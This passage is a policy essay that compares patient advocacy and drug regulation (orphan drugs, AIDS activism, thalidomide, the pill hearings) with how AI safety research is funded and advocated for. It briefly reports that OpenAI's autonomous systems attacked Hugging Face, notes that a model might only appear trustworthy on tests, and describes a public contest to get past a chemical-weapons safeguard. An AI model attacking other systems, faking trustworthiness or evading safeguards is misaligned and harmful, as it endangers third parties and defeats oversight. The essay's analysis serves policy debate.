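The law raised the number of trials by about 180% in the first three years and by less than half as much after that. *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008) concludes that the law had a lasting effect only for the more common of the rare diseases. A tax credit makes research cheaper without adding customers, and for the rarest diseases, Yin thinks companies mostly tested drugs they had already discovered.

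That finding needs some caution, because only nine of the rare diseases in his earlier paper had more than 100,000 patients. There is also contrary evidence in *The economics of pharmaceutical development* (Matheny 2013), which found no significant jump in prescriptions at the point where a disease becomes rare enough to qualify. More trials may not have led to more treatment, at least for diseases near the limit.

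### Splitting common diseases into rare ones

A company can also qualify for orphan status by seeking approval for a small group of patients within a common disease. At a congressional hearing in 1990, the head of a biotechnology company accused his rival Amgen of this "salami slicing". Amgen had won orphan status for an anaemia drug by defining its use narrowly, although doctors could use it for several other conditions.

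Yin estimated that at least a quarter of the trials the law produced were for artificially narrow subsets of common diseases. In about 10% of the total, companies had relabelled trials they would have run anyway. Doctors prescribed these drugs several times as often as the size of the approved group would suggest, presumably because many prescriptions were for patients outside that group.

Some of the subdivisions make medical sense, because a drug may work only for a small group, as gefitinib did in lung cancer. Yin extrapolated from his results to the 240 orphan drugs on the market and attributed about 60 to artificial splitting and another 60 to better targeting. This makes it hard to interpret the increase that critics often quote in the orphan share of new drugs, from 5% in the late 1980s to 43% in 2023 (Medical Xpress, 2023).

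The law could also keep prices high after a disease had stopped being rare. Inhaled pentamidine, the pneumonia drug that AIDS patients and their doctors had tested themselves, became an orphan drug when there were few known AIDS cases. As the epidemic grew, other companies wanted to sell cheaper versions, but the manufacturer's exclusive rights kept them out. In 1990 Congress voted to remove a drug's orphan status once too many people had the disease it treated, but President Bush blocked the change.

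### Recent changes to the law

In February 2026 Congress settled a dispute over what an orphan drug's exclusive rights cover. Catalyst had approval to sell a drug for adults with a rare muscle disease and charged about $375,000 a year for it. The FDA then approved another company's cheaper version for children. Catalyst sued, and in 2021 an appeals court ruled that its rights covered everyone with the disease. In 2025 a second court ruled the same way in a case about a seizure drug for young children. The new law limits exclusive rights to the use the FDA has approved, as Cooley's *Better Late Than Never?* (2026) explains.

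This gives other companies a reason to test a drug in patients whom the first company left out. But Cooley also expects the FDA could grant more periods of exclusivity within a single disease, so companies may still gain from dividing the disease up.

The same legislation extended a voucher programme for rare childhood diseases until September 2029, according to Spencer Fane's *Congress Extends Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program Through 2029* (2026). A company that successfully develops a treatment for one of these diseases gets a voucher for a faster FDA review of another drug. It can sell the voucher, often for more than $100 million. A 2025 law also exempted more orphan drugs from Medicare price negotiations, which increases the reward for developing them and the cost to taxpayers.

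### Who pays for independent AI safety research

Most of the large private funders of AI safety research have a financial stake in AI companies:

| Funder | Where the money comes from | Support for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna | Planned about $40 million in grants from a single 2025 call for technical research |
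| Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife, Wendy | $10 million for 27 projects in 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic | About $34 million in grants in 2025, mostly related to AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | A stake in OpenAI, 26% when the company restructured in October 2025 | Part of a $25 billion commitment that also covers health research |
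| Anthropic's seven co-founders | Their shares in Anthropic | Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, with no stated share for safety |

The last two could eventually be much larger than the others. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, its founders' pledges would come to about $30 billion if they together own a tenth of the company. Spending 1% of that on AI safety each year would provide $300 million, more than seven times the amount in Coefficient Giving's call.

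Some money comes from elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, received cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. In 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, promised $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, but that initiative is mostly concerned with how AI affects democracy, education, culture and work, not with technical safety.

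A donor who owns shares in an AI company is in a different position from the company, and may support a policy that could reduce the value of those shares. Tallinn did so in 2023 when, as an investor in Anthropic, he signed an open letter asking all labs to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. The Future of Life Institute, which he helped to found, organised the letter.

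But the studies of patient groups suggest that funders can have an effect without telling anyone what to think, just by choosing recipients whose views they find reasonable. If most funders know and invest in the same few labs, a researcher who thinks those labs should not exist may find it harder to get a grant than one who wants to help them. Nobody appears to have tested this systematically. A useful start would be for funders to publish their holdings in AI companies, and for grantees to disclose which of their funders have such holdings.

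### A donor that bought a seat at a lab

AI safety donors have tried something like the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's approach once. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected to do more good through this partnership than through the money.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Open Philanthropy had gained a vote on OpenAI's direction for a few years, but no published terms tied the grant to particular safety research or gave Open Philanthropy rights if that research stopped. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's contract with Vertex had both kinds of terms. Such terms would be hard to get from a frontier lab today, because a $40 million grant would not cover one day of OpenAI's research. A grant that size could still greatly help a small company that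 wants to build safety tools.

### Shared tools for testing

The clinics, registry and laboratory tests for cystic fibrosis made it easier for any company to research the disease. AI safety researchers have started to build similar shared tools. In 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software for building and running tests of AI models, so researchers don't have to write everything from scratch. The US National Science Foundation is paying $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets academics examine the inner workings of large models that they could not afford to run themselves.

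These tools are useful even when nobody can predict which project will succeed, and they cost little compared with building a large model. The main limit is that the American project only works with models whose developers have published the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Academics therefore cannot use it to look inside the most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

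### Prizes

A prize pays only for results, so the funder does not have to guess who will produce them. AI safety funders have tried several small ones. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, paid $274,000 for 32 proposals on how to get a model to reveal what it knows. Another competition offered $250,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Its judges gave third prizes to 11 of the 99 entries and decided that none deserved a first or second prize.

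Prizes work best when it is easy to tell who has won. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past a new defence against dangerous requests about chemical weapons, and it paid $55,000 to those who succeeded. Judging was simple because entrants either got the forbidden answers or did not. A prize for making a very capable model trustworthy would be harder to judge, since a model that only appears trustworthy might pass the same tests. Researchers also have to pay for computing power before they win anything, which favours people who already have it.

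### Promises to buy

In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries, provided the vaccines met a set standard. The commitment gave companies customers, which Yin found a tax credit could not do.

No government appears to have made a comparable promise for an AI safety tool that does not exist yet, but people have suggested related ideas. A 2025 memo for the Federation of American Scientists proposed that US agencies give preference to interpretable AI when they buy systems for important uses. In 2024, researchers at the Center for a New American Security suggested letting chipmakers sell more freely abroad if they built chips with features that help prevent misuse.

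Governments already attach conditions to the AI they buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and political neutrality. People disagree about those standards, but the order shows that an administration can use purchasing to influence how models behave without passing a law. A promise to buy safer models would need a test that companies could not simply train their models to pass.

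### Tax credits

The United States gives companies a tax credit for research, and in 2025 Congress restored their ability to deduct the full cost of domestic research immediately. An AI company can benefit from both whether it is making a model safer or more powerful. No country appears to have a separate tax credit for AI safety research.

Such a credit would be easy to abuse. The FDA can estimate how many people have a disease, yet companies still made common diseases look rare. Tax officials would have no agreed definition of AI safety work to apply. A company could also claim the credit for work it had already planned, as drug companies did for about a tenth of the trials attributed to the Orphan Drug Act.

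The credit would also do little for a lab that owes no tax because it is losing money, as OpenAI was in 2025. Congress could make the credit refundable, so that the government paid such companies in cash, but taxpayers would then be subsidising some of the best-funded research in the world. A credit restricted to money that companies give to universities and independent nonprofits would be easier to defend, because officials could check the payments and the labs would not be evaluating their own work.

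## Differences between medicine and AI that limit the comparison

The Orphan Drug Act suited both patients and drug companies, because patients wanted more drugs and the companies could make money selling them. Many AI safety advocates want companies to slow or pause development of the most powerful AI. A tax credit can make extra research worthwhile, but it can't make up for what a company would lose by holding back its main product while its competitors carry on.

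### Speeding up and slowing down

Most patient movements wanted faster research and approval. This gave AIDS activists allies in the drug industry and the Bush administration, though they distrusted both. An AI safety advocate who asks a lab to delay a model is asking it to give up revenue, and will find fewer allies in business or among opponents of regulation. This makes it harder to negotiate with companies, and laws that reward them for doing more are of little use.

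People with AIDS knew that delay was killing them. If delaying an AI model prevented a disaster, nobody would know whose life it had saved, while the lost benefits would be easy to describe. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease, because AI can help with drug discovery, medical scans and much of the economy. That assumes the model would do more good than harm, and people would use the delay to find out whether it would. But patients made much the same argument to the FDA, and they were sometimes right.

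The difference matters less to advocates who mainly want more safety research, since a lab can do more of it without halting everything else. Patient groups didn't always want speed, either. TAG asked the FDA to wait for better evidence on saquinavir, the National Breast Cancer Coalition refused to campaign for bone marrow transplants, and both groups remained influential.

### Harms that nobody can count yet

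Officials could count AIDS deaths, but the gravest harms that AI safety advocates fear, such as people losing control of a very capable system, have not happened. So advocates can't calculate research dollars per death, as patient groups did, or check a safety test against the catastrophe it is meant to help prevent. They also can't speak for future victims with the authority of patients speaking about their own disease.

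Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that the dangers of AI are harder for regulators to anticipate than those of medicines. Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver, and they have decades of data on how often it happens and what follows. AI developers have no comparable list of dangers, and testers tend to look for problems they have already imagined. Banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

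Distant harms also make it harder to recruit people. In June 2025 Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* observed that most people were enjoying their new chatbots and that AI had not yet had a "trigger event", as the anti-nuclear movement had with Chernobyl. Since then, bereaved families have drawn attention to chatbots, and OpenAI's autonomous systems have attacked Hugging Face. These events show that AI can do harm, but they are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Leicht adds that a popular movement can lose credibility if people think professionals created it. This was less of a risk for AIDS activism, because many of the activists had the disease themselves.

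The best reply is that officials sometimes act on a well-founded suspicion. An FDA reviewer kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market before she had heard of any babies injured by it.

### Who can stop a product

Patients could influence public research through Congress and seats on the panels that award grants. Neither route gives advocates much influence over AI research, because companies control most of it. Drug companies also outspent NIH, by about two to one in 2023, but activists could still influence them because every company needed the FDA's permission to sell a drug.

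Carpenter and Ezell explain why that permission was so powerful. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they keep returning to the same agency and want it to trust them. Officials can see which trials a company is running, and the drug they approve is the same drug that patients later take. An AI model can change after approval, because a customer can retrain it or connect it to new tools, and either change may make it more dangerous. Developing a model can also be risky even if the company never sells it, since somebody could steal it and use it, whereas a failed drug usually goes unused.

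Regulators would also need many more people. US agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI has nothing close to that.

Carpenter and Ezell don't think these problems make approval impossible. Training the largest models takes so much computing power that data centre owners could detect it, and the expense may keep the number of developers small. Out of Control argues against pre-approval because it favours big companies, which can afford lawyers and delays, over start-ups and universities. Both could be right, since an industry with few companies is easier to regulate, and regulation may keep new companies out.

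The American government already holds back some AI models, but advocates have no published standard to argue over like the one AIDS activists had. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised the lack of such a standard in July.

### Critics who want different things

AIDS activists disagreed about many things, but they agreed that a treatment should keep people alive. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement has a similar common purpose in slowing and reversing global warming. AI's critics have no such shared goal. Hollywood writers worry about their jobs, residents about a local data centre, and safety researchers about superintelligence.

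A movement this varied will struggle to choose five priorities for a meeting, which ACT UP managed to do before it met the FDA. If a lab offered one seat on a research panel, a screenwriter, a bereaved parent and a specialist in deceptive models would each use it differently. Success for one group may also do nothing for the others. The screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 won limits on how studios could use AI, but those limits did not affect what the labs studied.

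Patients were less united than they look in hindsight. They quarreled over saquinavir and over whether to meet with officials. But they could settle some disputes by counting deaths in a trial, and AI's critics cannot do that when one group fears unemployment and another fears extinction.

Groups can still support the same rule for different reasons. In 2023 an official US advisory committee called for a system for reporting harm from AI, citing the FDA's system for reporting drug side effects as a reference point. Parents, workers and safety researchers could all use those reports. Rogers suggests the groups meet regularly to look for a common aim, though many people in the field doubt the groups would find one.

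### How much time there is

Some forecasters think AI safety advocates have much less time than patient movements took to get results. The FDA issued its accelerated approval rules almost six years after ACT UP was founded. Alzheimer's advocates campaigned for more than fifteen years before their large budget increases, and the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation got an approved drug fourteen years after its first payment to Aurora.

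In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration from AI by November. They wrote the update quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

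The later dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an April and May survey about AI that could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records.

| Who made the forecast | What they expect | When |
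|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Superforecasters | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals | Median of 2047 |
| AI experts | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals | Median of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |

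The last two rows assume that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. The difference in what the forecasts measure can't explain a gap of more than twenty years, because AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would easily pass the survey's test.

Recent experience is a reason to give the later dates less weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But people who misjudge short-term progress can still be right about the next twenty years.

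The short forecasts have also moved a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group as the November forecasts, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Advocates who plan around a single date will probably have to change their plans.

If the shortest forecasts are right, a new campaign for public funding or a new law may succeed too late. AIDS activists made some of their gains faster, though. Fauci endorsed parallel track eight months after the Rockville demonstration, and activists won their committee seats at NIH after a year-long campaign. Lifland and colleagues also assume in their forecast that there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and the forecast would no longer apply if advocates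 won such a slowdown.

### Safety research that speeds deployment

Better AIDS drugs did not make HIV more dangerous, but AI safety research can add to the danger it is meant to reduce by helping companies sell more powerful AI and pay for the next model.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, published a way to train AI using people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They wanted AI to learn goals that are hard to write down as rules. In 2022 OpenAI reported that it had trained a small language model with this method, and that people preferred its answers to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI then used similar training for ChatGPT, whose success intensified the AI race that many safety advocates now want to slow.

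Making AI safer can lead to more accidents if people respond by using it more. Suppose customers give an AI agent a million tasks a day, and it does something dangerous in one of every 1,000. That makes 1,000 dangerous failures a day. Safety researchers then cut the rate to one in 5,000, and customers trust the agent enough to give it ten million tasks a day. It now fails dangerously 2,000 times a day.

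This weakens the case for simply spending more on safety, whether the money comes from governments, donors or tax credits. If a grant pays for work that a lab had already planned, the lab can spend the money it saves on making its models more capable.

But some safety research slows deployment. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because its own alignment tests found problems. Labs may also release their models whether or not anyone has made them safer, and then people are better off with the research. A funder would have to judge each project by what the lab is likely to do with the result.

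### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Some health campaigns called for more caution, and in that respect at least they are closer to AI safety advocacy. The most successful of these followed a drug disaster that the United States mostly avoided.

Frances Kelsey had been a medical officer at the FDA for about a month when she received the application for thalidomide in September 1960. Companies had sold the drug in Europe since about 1957, and her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be easy for a newcomer to review. In an oral history for the FDA, she explained that a company at that time could start selling a drug if the agency did not object within 60 days.

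Merrell, the American company, sent about thirty doctors' reports, many of them more like testimonials than scientific studies. Kelsey and two colleagues told the company that its application was incomplete, and they still found gaps in the resubmission. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about patients who had developed painful nerve damage on thalidomide. She thought that if the drug could do that to adults in a few months, it might harm a fetus that was exposed for longer. Merrell had almost no evidence about its use in pregnancy. The company kept calling her because it wanted to start selling the drug before Christmas, when sedatives sold best.

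Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects, and later said her objections had been "on theoretical grounds". In November 1961 Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug after reports possibly linking it to birth defects. Many of the affected babies had missing or shortened limbs. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States.

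About 20,000 Americans had taken thalidomide anyway, because the FDA had little control over drug trials. Merrell had given the pills to more than 1,000 doctors and told many of them not to worry much about keeping records. FDA staff did not learn how many doctors had the drug until April 1962. They linked ten of the American cases to Merrell's pills and the rest to pills from overseas.

Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought companies charged too much and advertised misleadingly. His proposals met resistance for years. In July 1962, the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story, which alarmed the public, and she recalled that the fighting over the law "suddenly melted away". FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* reports that both houses of Congress passed the bill unanimously on 2 October. President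 Kennedy signed it eight days later, less than three months after the story appeared.

Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could no longer sell it just because the FDA had missed a deadline. The new law and the regulations that followed also required companies to show the agency their evidence before testing a drug in people, and required researchers to obtain patients' consent. ACT UP's members later fought to speed up this system.

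Clarke suggests in *50 Years Ago* that the law might never have been proposed without Kelsey and two members of Congress. But Kefauver had introduced a bill before most Americans had heard of thalidomide. The scandal probably did less to start the campaign than to get a bill passed and add safety measures drafted by the FDA.

Patients had little part in getting the 1962 US drug law passed. Besides Kelsey and Kefauver, one of the most important people was Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist who spent six weeks in Germany investigating the birth defects caused by thalidomide. She brought back photographs and testified to a House committee considering the bill.

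### The 1970 hearings on the contraceptive pill

Women who used the contraceptive pill had to demand to be heard. The FDA approved the pill in 1960, and by the end of the decade researchers had linked it to blood clots. The journalist Barbara Seaman wrote a book about the dangers, and in January 1970 Senator Gaylord Nelson opened hearings on them. Women and Social Movements' *Senator Nelson's 'Pill Hearings'* reports that only two of the witnesses were women, both physicians, and that no witness testified as a user of the pill.

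D.C. Women's Liberation, a feminist group led by Alice Wolfson, interrupted to ask why. Its members also shouted, "Why are you using women as guinea pigs?" Security officers cleared them from the room. In Oberlin College's *Opening Eyes*, Corfman, a scientist who was there to testify, recalls telling the senators that the protesters had "something important to say".

PBS's *The Pill and the Doctor/Patient Relationship* explains that the women wanted users to know the pill's risks and decide for themselves, not to ban it. In a 1970 Gallup poll, two-thirds of the women surveyed said their doctors had never warned them about the risks. Some doctors thought women were too emotional or suggestible to hear about side effects.

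The witnesses had their own interests. Time's *The Pill on Trial* counted seven determined critics for every defender and noted that the first witness, Hugh Davis, had helped invent a rival contraceptive device. That device, the Dalkon Shield, went on sale soon afterwards, and its manufacturer stopped selling it in the United States in 1974 after reports of serious infections and deaths.

In June 1970, about five months after the first protest, the FDA ordered manufacturers to include a leaflet for patients with the pill. Organised medicine and industry opposed this, according to the FDA's *Patient Package Insert for Oral Contraceptives*. Officials could grant what the protesters had asked for without proving that the pill was too dangerous to sell. The protesters also had an audience, as Women and Social Movements' *Radical Women* reports that 87% of American women followed the hearings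 and that pill use fell for three months before recovering.

Morris, in *Patient Package Inserts*, describes a 1975 survey of how well the pill's leaflet worked. The great majority of users said they had read it, but only 54% of those readers remembered blood clots when asked to name the pill's most important side effect. Another weakness, according to LSU Law Center's *Legally Mandated Warnings for Oral Contraceptives*, is that a woman gets the leaflet after she has decided to take the pill.

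The broader changes took longer. In 1975 consumer and women's groups asked the FDA to require leaflets for all prescription drugs. *The Patient Package Insert and Pharmacist Liability* (Walker, 1979) describes a fuller leaflet for the pill that became compulsory in April 1978, and objections that the FDA had no authority to require such leaflets. In 1980 the agency adopted a rule requiring leaflets for ten more kinds of drug, but the Reagan administration cancelled it two years later.

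*How the Pill Gave Birth to the Women's Health Movement* (Society for Menstrual Cycle Research, 2010) also credits the hearings with helping to lower the pill's dose of oestrogen, the hormone linked to clots. Modern pills contain about a tenth as much as the first one. The hearings were not the only cause, since British regulators had already advised doctors in December 1969 to use lower doses. Seaman and Wolfson met during a break in the testimony and later helped create the National Women's Health Network, which still campaigns today.

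### What AI safety advocates have now

AI safety advocates have more technical experts than the pill protesters did, and like Kefauver before July 1962, they have proposals ready. Waging Nonviolence notes that a disaster tends to amplify an existing movement rather than create one. But Americans learned about thalidomide mainly from injuries in other countries, and the worst AI accidents may leave no safe place from which to learn.

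It may also be hard to tell what caused the harm. Thalidomide produced a rare and distinctive injury, and doctors still took years to identify the cause. A German doctor, H. Weicker, wrote to American hospitals asking whether they had seen similar births. Few had, which seemed to clear thalidomide because he wrongly believed it was on sale there. It was not, so their answer was actually evidence against the drug. AI companies often release a model in many countries at once, so researchers rarely have an unexposed country for comparison.

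Kelsey had the power to keep a drug off the market while she waited for evidence. If a law gave US officials the same power over AI but covered only sales, it could still leave the gap that Merrell used, because labs use some models internally before releasing them. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators might also have to approve large training runs.

The pill protesters' demand for information about risks is the easiest to copy. Labs already publish long reports on how they tested their models, and advocates could press for shorter and franker ones. But while a woman who read the leaflet could avoid the pill's risks by not taking it, someone who reads that an AI model might help a stranger make a biological weapon can't avoid that risk by not using the model.
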